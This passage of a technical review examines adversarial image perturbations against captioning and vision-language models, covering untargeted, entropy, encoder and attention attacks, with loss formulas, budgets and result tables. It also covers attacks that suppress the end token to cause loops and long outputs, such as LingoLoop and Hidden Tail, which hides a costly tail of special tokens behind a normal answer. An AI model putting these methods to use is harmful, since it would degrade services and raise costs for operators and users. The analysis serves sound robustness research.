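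|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | Two | 3.1 |
| man | 0.50 | 0.50 | boy | 1.2 |
| throwing | 0.30 | 0.70 | holding | 0.2 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.10 | the | 3.1 |
| frisbee | 0.80 | 0.20 | ball | 2.3 |
| in | 0.50 | 0.50 | on | 1.4 |
| a | 0.70 | 0.30 | the | 1.3 |
| park | 0.50 | 0.50 | field | 0.4 |
| (end) | 0.90 | 0.10 | with | 3.4 |

The four content words receive 1.9 of the total push of 3.0. "Throwing" and "park" need the smallest shifts to change, so a very weak attack might produce "A man holding a frisbee in a field", which is fluent and could be true. The push on a word depends on how uncertain the model is about it, not on its part of speech. The preposition "in" gets a stronger push than "frisbee" because several prepositions would fit after "frisbee", but few objects fit after "throwing a".

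The attack also favors fluent text because it pushes up likely rival words more strongly than unlikely ones. After "A man throwing a", it pushes "ball" up with a strength of 0.08. If "of" has a probability of one in a million at that point, the attack pushes it up with a strength of only 0.000001.

The gap between uncertain and near-certain words grows over many steps. Suppose that only two words compete at a position and that the attacker can directly change s, the difference between their logits. The push on s is 1/(1 + eˢ). If s falls at this rate, s + eˢ falls by one per unit of time. A word that starts at a probability of 0.8 has an s of 1.4 and reaches even odds after about 4.4 units of time. A word that starts at 0.99 has an s of 4.6 and needs about 103 units.

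This suggests that a small budget should mainly change a caption's content. A larger budget is also likely to damage the grammar, for two reasons. First, the attack can then suppress words that were nearly certain, and it gains as much from them as from other words. Lowering a function word's probability from 0.99 to 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, the same as lowering a content word's from 0.3 to 0.0003. Second, every pixel the attacker changes affects many logits at once, and a strong perturbation can produce image features unlike any the decoder received in training. The decoder was never trained to keep a word like "of" improbable where it would be ungrammatical when given such features.

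This expectation is an inference from the loss and could be wrong. It assumes that uncertain words respond to the image at least as strongly as certain ones. A pixel's effect on the loss depends on both the push and how much the pixel changes the logits, and the formula 1 − p covers only the push.

*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives some reason for caution about assuming that a model's most uncertain words depend on the image. It examines the text that vision-language models write while reasoning about an image. Removing the image changed the model's internal representations more for words about shapes and positions than for the most uncertain words, which often introduced a check or a correction. Uncertainty in such text seems to come largely from the language. The assumption is more plausible for captions, which contain few checks or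 corrections and whose uncertain words more often name something in the picture.

Researchers could test it directly. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes a suitable measurement, which adds random noise to the visual input and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each token:

D = Σₖ p(k) log (p(k) / p̃(k))

Here p and p̃ are the probabilities of token k without and with the noise. A large D means the token depends heavily on the image. Repeating the measurement with adversarial perturbations of increasing size would show whether nouns and verbs shift before articles and prepositions.

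### Two captions from Show, Attend and Tell

The claim that attacked captions lose their grammar comes from an untargeted attack. In a paper mostly about targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues applied their untargeted loss to Show, Attend and Tell and printed two of the resulting captions, both of which they described as meaningless and ungrammatical.

They did not count the ungrammatical captions, score fluency or compare the attack with random noise of the same size. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the attack itself made the captions ungrammatical or whether any disturbance to the image would have done so. Small recurrent models sometimes produce odd captions even for ordinary photographs.

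Later results make random disturbance a less likely explanation, at least for newer models. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations of the image barely reduced the performance of vision-language models on unattacked images. On attacked images, the same transformations raised performance from near zero to about the level of models trained to resist attacks. An adversarial perturbation therefore has a specific effect that random changes do not reproduce and can even undo. However, these models were much larger than Show, Attend and Tell.

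The size of the perturbation matters too. In their targeted attacks on the same model, Xu and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations across their two methods ranged from 0.27 to 9.3. They did not vary the weight for the untargeted attack. If grammar breaks only under strong perturbations, two examples are too few to determine how strong they must be.

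The choice of model may also have contributed to the broken sentences. Show, Attend and Tell receives image features at every step, so a perturbation can directly disturb any word, including an article or a preposition. Its decoder also learned English only from captions, so it may have a weaker language prior than a large language model. The paper doesn't test either explanation directly, but both are reasons not to assume that newer models behave the same way.

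### OpenFlamingo at two budgets

Flickr30k is another collection of photographs with human captions. Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo with 500 steps of APGD on 1,000 images from each dataset. The four-shot scores come from attacks that did not change the example images.

| Budget | COCO, zero-shot | COCO, four-shot | Flickr30k, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.0 | 94.6 | 59.6 |
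| 1/255 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 7.5 |
| 4/255 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Measured by CIDEr, the captions lost most of their accuracy even at the smaller budget, and giving the model four correct examples hardly helped. The examples show the model what a well-formed caption looks like, but we can't tell from CIDEr whether they kept the attacked captions more fluent.

In a separate test on 100 images with the smaller budget, the CIDEr score was 73.9 after one step, 19.4 after 100 steps and 7.5 after 5,000. Most of the captions had probably become false well before the last step, but the score kept falling. This is consistent with a loss that keeps growing after the caption has changed.

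The printed captions give a better idea of the language. The table shows what the model wrote for five photographs at each budget.

| Photograph | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket. | Pitbull getting a flu shot |
| Japanese food | Serena Williams and her husband, Alexis Ohanian, at the inauguration. | A young boy holding railroad tracks in front of a train. |
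| Couple in a restaurant | A model of a model railway station. | Aiwan-e-Sadr (House of Wisdom) in Islamabad, Pakistan, |
| Banana | A pug in an onion. | Armadillo is riding armadillo. |
| Giraffes | A girl surfing in the sand. | "spider web", eight times |

At the smaller budget, all five captions are fluent and false. At the larger budget, the captions about the flu shot and the railroad tracks are still fluent, although "Pitbull" lacks an article. The caption about Islamabad ends with a comma, as if unfinished. The armadillo caption repeats its noun, and the last caption is entirely repetition. For a photograph of elephants, the model wrote "Possum yawning and possum yawning again", which is grammatical but also repetitive.

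The difference between the budgets is roughly what the gradient would lead us to expect, with false content at 1/255 and some damage to the language at 4/255. But even the smaller budget replaced whole captions rather than just a few uncertain words, which fits the gradient less well. The replacement about Serena Williams reads like the caption of a press photograph. A change of one brightness level per pixel looks small to a viewer but can evidently have a large effect on the decoder. OpenFlamingo learned from web pages as well as plain descriptions, so it can continue fluently in many styles once the image features point away from the original scene.

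The damage at the larger budget also differs in kind. If the attack mainly overcame the model's confidence in function words, the captions should contain errors like "A man throwing of frisbee". In the printed captions, neighboring words are mostly in a sensible order, and the problem is repetition instead.

These captions are selected examples, so they do not show how often each kind of text occurs. Schlarmann and Hein printed eight photographs for each budget and did not count how many captions were ungrammatical or repetitive. The model sometimes continued past its caption and started another, so they cut off any text after a second "Output:". This makes the captions easier to score but can hide some of what the model wrote.

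LLaVA-1.5's captions look closer to what the gradient suggests. *VEAttack* compares them before and after an APGD attack and finds that the incorrect captions tend to keep part of the original's structure or subject. Phrases such as "in the water" and "spraying water" survived in captions that were otherwise wrong.

Teacher forcing may explain why parts of the original caption survive. Suppose that caption was "A bear standing in the water". The attack lowers the probability of "in the water" after "A bear standing", but the model may now begin with "A dog playing". "In the water" is still a natural continuation, and the loss did not directly penalize it after that opening. What survives probably also depends on the attack's strength, since a stronger combination of attacks cut LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score to 3.1, compared with 13.1 for APGD alone.

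### Raising the model's uncertainty

Another kind of untargeted attack does not use a caption's probability at all. It makes the model less certain about its next word, as measured by the entropy of the probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and highest if all tokens are equally probable. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum is about 10.8 nats. An attack that reached this maximum would make a decoder that samples its words write random tokens, whereas the ordinary untargeted loss can be very high even when the caption is fluent.

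An attack that partly succeeds can still leave the caption grammatical. If the probability is split equally among ten suitable words, the entropy is 2.3 nats, and any of the ten continues the sentence properly. With greedy decoding, the caption does not change until another word becomes more probable than the top one.

Entropy attacks also push harder on uncertain words than on nearly certain ones, but the difference is smaller than with the ordinary loss. When two words compete, the push on the difference s between their logits is s × p × (1 − p), where p is the leading word's probability. This is about 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 0.045 when p is 0.99, a ratio of about five, compared with 20 for the ordinary loss. An entropy attack on every word therefore puts relatively more pressure on nearly certain words, which include much of the grammar. The push falls to zero when the two words are equally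 probable, so the attack has a limit that the ordinary attack lacks.

In *Few Tokens Matter*, He, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker needs to disturb only some of the words. Earlier entropy attacks raised uncertainty at every position. But only about 20% of the tokens had high entropy, and these disproportionately influenced the rest of the output. Attacking those tokens alone changed the meaning about as much as attacking all of them. They built an attack that targets such tokens using a reusable bank of vulnerable ones, and report success rates of 93–95%.

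The first version of the paper says that such an attack needs a much smaller budget. A revised version, *High-Entropy Tokens as Multimodal Failure Points in Vision-Language Models* (2025), says instead that the attack optimizes fewer positions in the text. That is a weaker claim, since an attack on fewer positions may still need the same change to the pixels. The revision also no longer says that the high-entropy tokens govern the output, only that much of the attack's influence is concentrated in them.

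*Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) suggests why an attack on these tokens could leave the grammar intact. According to the paper, the lowest-entropy tokens mostly complete linguistic structures, while the highest-entropy tokens determine how the text continues. Its training method uses adversarial images to make a model explore different answers, and it leaves some of the lowest-entropy tokens out of the attack's objective because perturbing them has little effect.

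Models also tend to go wrong at uncertain tokens without any attack. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) found that when reasoning models hallucinate, or describe something the image does not show, the errors start overwhelmingly at high-entropy transitions in the text. Attacking such tokens may therefore worsen an existing weakness, after which the model continues fluently from its mistake. However, this evidence comes from long reasoning texts, and a ten-word caption has only one or two tokens in its most uncertain 20%.

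The results of He and colleagues also contain an indirect sign of fluency. In the first version of the paper, attacks on high-entropy tokens turned 35–49% of harmless outputs into harmful ones, and in the revised version the figure is 20–31%. A response usually has to be intelligible to count as harmful, so a substantial share of the attacked outputs was probably readable. The harmful rate does not show whether the remaining outputs were fluent and harmless or incoherent.

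### Captions from newer models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* that conventional untargeted attacks often work poorly on vision-language models. An image has many correct captions, so pushing the model away from one may only lead it to another.

The frisbee example shows how this could happen, since "A man holding a frisbee in a field" might be just as true as the original. But Schlarmann and Hein overcame this problem on OpenFlamingo. They pushed the model away from a single human caption, and with enough steps, the new captions had little in common with any of the human captions for the image. The objection is stronger for weak attacks and for perturbations made on a different model. Sun and colleagues, for example, made their perturbations without access to the target model, and their untargeted attack had a success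 rate of only 19.0% on Flickr30k, by their own CIDEr-based measure.

Li and colleagues designed an attack called MABA that targets the meaning of the image instead of the words of one caption. It uses a separate encoder to push the image's features away from those of a matching text. In one example, the human caption describes a black bird eating an apple, and after the attack the model produced the bizarre but grammatical caption "A person is riding a boat with a large crocodile on top of it."

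In another example, the attack changed the subject of the caption but kept the model's usual way of describing things. Without the attack, the model described a vibrant bouquet arranged in a white vase against a striped background. After the attack, it described "a vibrant and colorful traditional costume" displayed against a wooden background. The two captions share an opening adjective, a main verb in the same form and a closing phrase about the background.

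*Break the Visual Perception* (2024) describes an untargeted attack on image features. When the prompt asked for one brief sentence, the attacked model captioned a photograph of a dog as "a person holding a cellphone" and a photograph of a dessert as "two people are standing together". Both captions are well formed.

MABA seriously reduced caption accuracy on models from 2025. GPT-4o scored accuracy by how closely each caption matched the meaning of the human captions, and the scores are converted here to a 0–100 scale.

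| Model | No attack | MABA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 26.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 79.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 81.3 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0 | 39.1 |

The judge's scale does not separate false captions from garbled ones. Li and colleagues describe scores between 25 and 50 as "semantic drift or broken meaning", which could apply to a fluent sentence about the wrong object or a garbled one about the right object. The printed examples suggest that fluent errors are common, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

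A larger language model did not make the captions much more accurate. The 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which share an encoder design, had similar scores under attack. Li and colleagues explain that the language model's output follows faithfully from image features that are already wrong. A larger model may still write more fluent captions, but testing this would require a separate measure of fluency.

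## Captions that repeat themselves or do not end

A caption can become meaningless even when each of its phrases is grammatical. In OpenFlamingo's "spider web" caption, for example, only the repetition is wrong. A description that never reaches its end token has a similar fault. In both cases, each word the decoder produces can still fit the words just before it, so bad grammar between neighboring words does not explain the result.

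### How a loop keeps itself going

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how repetition affects a language model's probabilities. They trained a text-only model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every word. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for instance, they would compare the second "oranges" with the first. More than 90% of the words in a sentence were more probable the second time it appeared than the first. Further repetitions raised the probabilities almost steadily until they leveled off.

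The probabilities rose fastest for sentences that already had a high probability under the model, such as those it would generate itself. But they also rose for strings of random words, so even an ungrammatical phrase can start a loop. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier. Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops, whereas sampling sometimes breaks them by drawing a less probable token.

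Immediate repetitions of a whole sentence make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text. But in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between how much models loop and how much repetition their training data contains. Models looped much less if their training made them ignore some of the repeated words. The two findings are compatible because names and set phrases recur often in ordinary text and could teach a model to copy.

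A loop also makes a caption less likely to end. After each complete phrase, the model may produce the end token or the first word of another repetition. If that word's probability rises to 0.97, the end token and all other tokens share the remaining 0.03.

### Where a model expects to stop

The decoder learns from its training text when to use the end token, just as it learns where to put articles and verbs. *NICGSlowDown* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with six positions, in which the end token's probability is 0.00 at the first four, 0.09 at the fifth and 0.91 at the last.

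For *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), Fu, Jiang and colleagues had four vision-language models each describe 10,000 unaltered images. They averaged the end token's probability by the part of speech of the preceding word. In all four models, the end token was much more probable after punctuation than after adjectives or adverbs.

This shows that the models assign more probability to stopping at the end of a sentence than in the middle of one. It shows less about how they recognize a complete sentence, because a model that has written a period has already ended the sentence, and the end token only determines whether another sentence follows. The averages also combine different contexts. For example, "red" could end "The bus is red" but not "A man in a red". Comparing the end token's probability after the same word in complete and incomplete phrases would be a better test of grammar.

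### How a falling probability lengthens the text

Suppose a model writes sentences of ten tokens and can stop only after a complete sentence. If it samples its tokens and the end token has probability p at each of these points, it writes 1/p sentences on average. The last column of the table assumes that the system cuts off the text at 500 tokens.

| Probability of stopping after a sentence | Expected length, no limit | Expected length, 500-token limit |
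|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 395 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 488 |

Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 adds only nine tokens, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 900 if there is no limit.

With greedy decoding, the caption lengthens abruptly. In the frisbee example, it ends after "park" until the attack makes "with" more probable than the end token. The model then continues, perhaps adding "with a dog", and the attack has to suppress the end token again at the next natural stopping point.

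### Early attacks on the end token

Longer captions take more computing time, so an attacker can use them to slow down a service or raise its costs. NICGSlowDown lengthened the captions of four recurrent captioning models by lowering the end token's logit relative to the other logits at every position. It also made the words of the current caption less probable, because the end token is hard to suppress after a caption that already sounds finished.

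On one model, the attack increased the average caption length by 484%. The 60-token limit probably determined this figure, since Chen and colleagues got exactly the same increase with three different settings. The model's BLEU score fell from 0.17 to 0.00, but this does not show that the added text was ungrammatical. Even if a 60-word caption began with a perfect ten-word description, only about a sixth of its words could match a ten-word human caption.

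*Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to larger models. Its attack, Verbose Images, lowers the end token's average probability, raises the model's uncertainty about every token, and makes its internal representations of the tokens more varied. The table gives results for COCO images with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 both use Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

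| Model | Average tokens, no attack | Average tokens, attacked | Share of mentioned objects not in the image, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 11%, 80% |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 12%, 52% |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 24%, 56% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 19%, 47% |

Random noise hardly changed caption length. On BLIP-2, raising uncertainty alone produced captions averaging 140 tokens, compared with 119 from suppressing the end token alone, probably because spreading probability over many tokens also lowers the end token's probability where the model would normally stop.

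The added text differed between models. For a picture of a banana and an apple, BLIP's caption began "A hand gesture of words with much fruit and knife body". BLIP-2's caption began fluently with a boy beside a lake but went on to "his hands with bird, crocodile, old man and his son". InstructBLIP's caption described a ship, a lighthouse and an airplane in well-formed sentences.

Gao and colleagues concluded that models with more advanced language models write more fluent text under this attack. MiniGPT-4's printed examples support this, since they are mostly fluent even though the attack made its output seven times as long. InstructBLIP's examples are also mostly fluent, but its output lengthened less, so the attack may have affected it less. However, there are only a few examples for each model.

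A modern language model does not guarantee readable text under attack. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an adapted version of Verbose Images on three newer models, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the clarity of the responses from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.88 to 4.34 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 4.55 to 2.48 on Xiaomi's MiMo-VL, and from 4.31 to 1.65 on Google's Gemma 3. However, this version had a larger budget of 64/255, and a low clarity score does not necessarily mean bad grammar, since grammatical text can be unclear if it repeats itself.

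### Loops made on purpose

LingoLoop suppresses the end token and also tries to cause repetition. It suppresses the end token most strongly after parts of speech that usually precede it. It also shrinks the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token, because Fu and colleagues found that these were smaller and less varied when a model looped. The table gives average lengths for 200 COCO images with a budget of 8/255 and a limit of 1,024 tokens.

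| Model | No attack | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86 | 332 | 1,002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 67 | 395 | 1,020 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89 | 346 | 798 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76 | 362 | 554 |

Weighting by part of speech contributed only modestly to this success. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing the end token equally at every position produced 844 tokens on average, and weighting the suppression by part of speech raised the average to 927. Shrinking the hidden states alone produced 562. The full attack, which also uses momentum, reached the limit of 1,024.

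The loops can last much longer. Fu and colleagues made images with responses limited to 2,048 tokens, then raised the limit to 32,000. The average response grew to 23,845 tokens, compared with 68 for unattacked images. That average is about three-quarters of the new limit, so most of the loops persisted, but some responses must have ended before reaching it.

In the printed examples, most of the repeated text is grammatical. Qwen2.5-VL-3B began a list with "a yellow and black striped sign" and went on to a building, a truck, a car and a bus in the same colors. It eventually reached "a yellow and black striped plane" and repeated that phrase until the end. For another image, it wrote a numbered list in which nearly every item was "A slice of bread with a bite taken out of it." Lists suit this attack because adding another item is always grammatical.

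A model can also answer correctly before it starts to loop. Fu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-3B an attacked image and asked which planet is closest to the Sun. The model named Mercury, added a paragraph about the planet, and then wrote hashtags that became a loop about space travel.

Long responses don't require exact repetition, so preventing a model from repeating itself does not restore its ability to stop. When the researchers barred the model from using any two-token sequence twice, responses under the LingoLoop attack still reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Responses under Verbose Images, which had averaged 328 tokens without the ban, also reached the limit. Responses to unattacked images tripled in length, from 68 tokens to 207.

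### A normal answer with a hidden tail

Hidden Tail leaves the readable part of the response almost intact. The attack optimizes the image so that the model gives its ordinary answer and then repeats a special token, such as the one that marks the start of a message. Chat services usually remove such tokens before displaying the text, so the user sees a normal answer but waits much longer for it to finish.

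Zhang and colleagues tested seven special tokens on Qwen2.5-VL, with ten images and a limit of 2,048 tokens. They used one set of questions to make the images and another to test them.

| Qwen2.5-VL | Total tokens | Visible tokens | Quality of visible text, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 79 | 4.72 |
| Hidden Tail, average of seven tokens | 1,715 | 165 | 4.69 |

About 90% of the attacked output was invisible. The visible text was twice as long as usual but scored almost the same for correctness, clarity and general quality. The attack can therefore keep the output from ending normally while leaving the sentences before that point readable, at least on this model. On Gemma 3, quality fell from 4.09 to 3.68.

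The attack was trained to produce a tail of 1,024 special tokens, but the model continued to about 1,550 on average. This is what one would expect if each repetition made the next more likely.

The attack needed a large perturbation. The figures in the table come from a budget of 64/255. With a budget of 8/255, no response reached the length limit, and the average length was only 164 tokens. Zhang and colleagues applied the budgets after the model's preprocessing had rescaled the image's values, so these budgets are not directly comparable with budgets for ordinary pixels.

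### Repetition as a side effect

LingoLoop and Hidden Tail are designed to cause repetition, so their loops show only what an attacker can force a model to do. The "spider web" caption is more informative about how a model behaves when its image features are merely wrong, because the untargeted attack that produced it was not designed to cause repetition.

Verbose Images tries to reduce repetition by encouraging variety, but Zhang and colleagues found much repeated content in the output it produced from newer models. This may be because repetition is the most probable continuation when a model has described everything it can but cannot stop.

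Attacks that only aim to make a caption wrong can also lengthen it. Chen and colleagues tested two such methods on their four recurrent models, with two ways of limiting the perturbation. The captions became longer in 15 of the 16 combinations, by as much as 87%, while random noise changed the length by at most 8%. Attacking a caption's content therefore seems to delay its ending somewhat, though far less than attacking the end token directly.

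Loops also occur without any attack. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, describes the same feedback from repeated text and argues that the decoding method is not the only cause.

Another kind of repetition, doubled tokens, affects diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens Are Anchors*, studied diffusion models that reused earlier calculations to save time. One wrote "The the sky is is a soft blue," in an otherwise fluent description of a barn. The share of responses with doubled tokens rose from zero to 89.7% when the model updated its calculations for the output every seventh step instead of every step.

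Zhao and colleagues measured repetition by counting identical neighboring tokens. If "spider" and "web" are each a single token, this measure would miss a caption that alternates between them, but a count of repeated word pairs would detect it.

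## Attacks on the image encoder and what the decoder does with corrupted features

An untargeted attack on a caption's probability pushes down the probability of every word in it, including articles and prepositions. If the new caption is ungrammatical, that may be why. Attacks on the encoder help test this explanation. In their purest form, they use a loss that compares only image features, so any grammar in the new caption comes from the decoder.

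These attacks require the encoder's weights but not the decoder's. Many models share a public encoder such as CLIP's, so one altered image can work on several of them, though it usually works less well on models with other encoders. In *VEAttack*, perturbations computed on CLIP cut the CIDEr score of LLaVA-1.5 from 115.5 to 3.7. Perturbations with twice the budget cut the score of Qwen-VL, which has a different encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2.

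### Imitating another image's features

Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, chose a target image instead of a target caption. They trained a network to produce a perturbation that gives the altered image nearly the same features as the target:

minimize ‖φ(I + δ) − φ(I_target)‖²

Here φ stands for the features at a chosen layer inside the encoder. The attack was an exact success if the model gave the altered image exactly the same caption as the target image. The researchers also counted looser successes, where the captions' METEOR similarity exceeded 0.15.

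| Model | Budget | Same caption | Similar caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | Smallest | 31.9% | 71.3% |
| Show and Tell | Largest | 64.1% | 90.1% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Smallest | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| Show, Attend and Tell | Largest | 66.7% | 95.3% |

The smallest budget was about 6/255, and the largest was at least five times as big.

For one target image, the attacks produced fluent captions even when they did not match the target caption, "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ...". Attacks that came close produced "a black and white dog sitting in a kitchen" and "a dog looks around while sitting in a room". One attack that counted as a failure produced "a dog looking around with open mouth". The only slip in the printed series is a missing article in "a dog that is laying down on ground".

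One would expect this if the altered image's features resemble those of a real photograph of a dog. Training included many such features, so the decoder writes the kind of sentence it learned to write for them. If the imitation is imperfect, the features match a slightly different dog picture, and the decoder writes a different but equally normal sentence.

Xu and colleagues' attack forced nearly every whole caption on Show, Attend and Tell but fewer than half on their copy of Show and Tell. With the imitation attack, the two models differ by only a few percentage points. Aafaq and colleagues explain that their method never has to send a gradient back through the decoder. The earlier gap therefore probably came largely from the difficulty of sending gradients back through Show and Tell's memory, rather than from its captions being resistant to false image features.

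### Pushing the features away from the original

Other encoder attacks have no target. They move the features away from those of the original image, wherever that leads. *VEAttack* does this by lowering the cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

minimize cos(f(I + δ), f(I))

The function f gives the features of the image's patches, the small squares that the encoder divides the image into. CLIP also computes a class token that summarizes the whole image, but captioning models such as LLaVA normally use only the patch features. With a budget of 4/255, attacking the patch features damaged LLaVA-1.5's captions more, leaving a CIDEr score of 7.1, compared with 25.5 for an attack on the class token alone.

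The paper explains this with an approximate bound. When an attack moves the class token, the patch features move at most about 3/√n times as far, where n is the number of patches. With 256 patches, that is 3/16, or about a fifth. The derivation assumes the encoder spreads its attention almost evenly over the patches, so the exact number is less reliable than the conclusion that the patch features move less than the class token.

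The attack was about equally effective on models of different sizes.

| Model | No attack | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, 9 billion parameters | 79.7 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 119.2 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

Extending the loss to the language model's internal states did not help the attack on COCO, where the score was 7.3 with the extension and 7.1 without it. Corrupting the patch features already seems to leave little accuracy for a further attack on the decoder to remove.

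The encoder attack also preserves less of the original caption than an attack on the caption's probability does. The probability attack left phrases such as "in the water" in LLaVA-1.5's false captions, but on the same photographs the encoder attack produced captions about a table and a bear, about food, and about a game controller. The probability attack targets the words of one sentence and can leave the scene's features partly intact, whereas the encoder attack removes the features the decoder would need to describe the scene.

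### When the decoder stops writing sentences

VT-Attack, the method in *Break the Visual Perception*, combines three losses. The first moves each patch's features away from their original values. The second moves them away from the center of their original cluster of similar patches, so that patches of the same object no longer resemble each other. The third lowers the similarity between the class token and the text features of the image's correct caption. It treats the caption as a whole and does not target particular articles or prepositions.

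The researchers printed captions from three models with a budget of 8/255. They also printed captions for the same photographs after an untargeted attack on the caption's probability, of the kind Schlarmann and Hein used. The following is a simple count of the captions that are not recognizable sentences or phrases.

| Model | Language model | Broken after the probability attack | Broken after VT-Attack |
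|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | LLaMA 2, 13 billion parameters | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Vicuna, 7 billion | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| mPLUG-Owl-2 | LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The unbroken captions are ordinary phrases that describe the wrong things. MiniGPT-4 captioned a bear on a cliff "a dog with a carrot in its mouth", and mPLUG-Owl-2 captioned a bridge over a river "a close up of a pair of pants". LLaVA's broken captions include "the a question, the the, the" for a white dog on grass and "the the, the, the, the, the, the" for a pair of sneakers.

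These are selected examples, so the proportions may not hold more widely, but they show that an attack can break a caption's grammar without suppressing function words. VT-Attack did not suppress them, and LLaVA still produced ungrammatical captions. On the same photographs, the attack that did suppress function words left every caption fluent.

The broken captions also don't look like what a decoder would produce from its language prior alone. A decoder that had lost the image but still followed the preceding text would put a noun or an adjective after "the", as English text almost always does, but LLaVA put another "the". It produced some of the most common words in English largely regardless of what came before them, so the corrupted features must have overridden the prior.

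LLaVA's answers to questions unrelated to the picture support this. When the researchers gave it an attacked image and asked for the capital of France, it answered "a person is holding a red glass ball". Asked what artificial intelligence is, it wrote "in the a, a in the a" and continued in the same way. A language model needs no image to answer either question, so the corrupted features interfered with knowledge that the model had learned from text.

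The researchers suggest that the weak point is LLaVA's connector, which is a single linear layer between the encoder and the language model. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use a larger network, called a Q-Former, that extracts selected information from the features. A result in *VEAttack* makes the suggestion more plausible. If W is the matrix of a linear connector and σ is its smallest singular value (the least by which it stretches any input), then

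‖change in what the language model receives‖ ≥ σ × ‖change in the features‖

A linear connector cannot completely cancel any disturbance as long as σ is above zero, but σ may be tiny. The formula also gives only the size of the change, not its effect on the text. A nonlinear connector could in principle map many strange inputs to familiar outputs.

The models' confidence in their answers fits the same pattern. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on its own answers, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens it chooses. The perplexity used to measure fluency comes from a separate language model. VT-Attack raised LLaVA's perplexity on its own answers from 1.7 to 4.5, but BLIP-2's only from 2.4 to 3.0 and mPLUG-Owl-2's from 2.0 to 2.5. The average probability per token fell from about 0.58 to 0.22 for LLaVA and from 0.41 to 0.33 for BLIP-2.

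On LLaVA, the damage also grew as the features moved further from normal. In the researchers' plots, the third loss alone left the patch features fairly close to their original distribution, and LLaVA's perplexity rose only to 2.2. The first loss alone moved them almost completely out of that distribution, and perplexity rose to 4.3. This suggests that the decoder can write fluently from features that misrepresent the image but resemble those of a real photograph, as in the imitation attack, and has more trouble with features unlike those of any photograph. BLIP-2 is an exception, since the third loss raised its perplexity slightly more than the others did.

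### Disturbing attention

In an encoder of this type, attention weights determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. Silva and colleagues attacked these weights in the encoder's last layer. Their loss multiplies each weight for the original image by the corresponding weight for the altered image and adds up the products:

minimize Σ A_original(r, c) × A_altered(r, c)

Suppose a patch originally gives three other patches weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying each original weight by its new value and adding the products gives 0.66 if the weights stay the same, but only 0.17 if the attack changes them to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. After that change, the patch draws mostly on a part of the image that originally had little weight. The calculation doesn't use a caption or label.

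On BLIP-2, this loss cut the CIDEr score on COCO from 129.1 to 7.9. A second loss, which moved the encoder's output features away from their original values, cut it only to 19.4, and both together cut it to 7.2. The researchers think the attack on attention harms captioning more because captioning depends on the relations between objects.

Of the five captions printed for the attention loss, described earlier, four are fluent and one is a loop. After the attack, BLIP-2 captioned images of a tray of food, a pizza or a skier with phrases such as "A bunch of grapes in a glass of water" and "A painting of a woman with a flower in her hair". Three of the four fluent captions open with "a photograph of", "A picture of" or "A painting of", although the model's captions for the unaltered images name the objects directly. Such an opening is true of nearly any image, so a decoder with poor visual information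 can use it with little risk of error. The loop, "black and white image of a", begins with the same kind of phrase and never names an object.

### A generator with a "language diversity" loss

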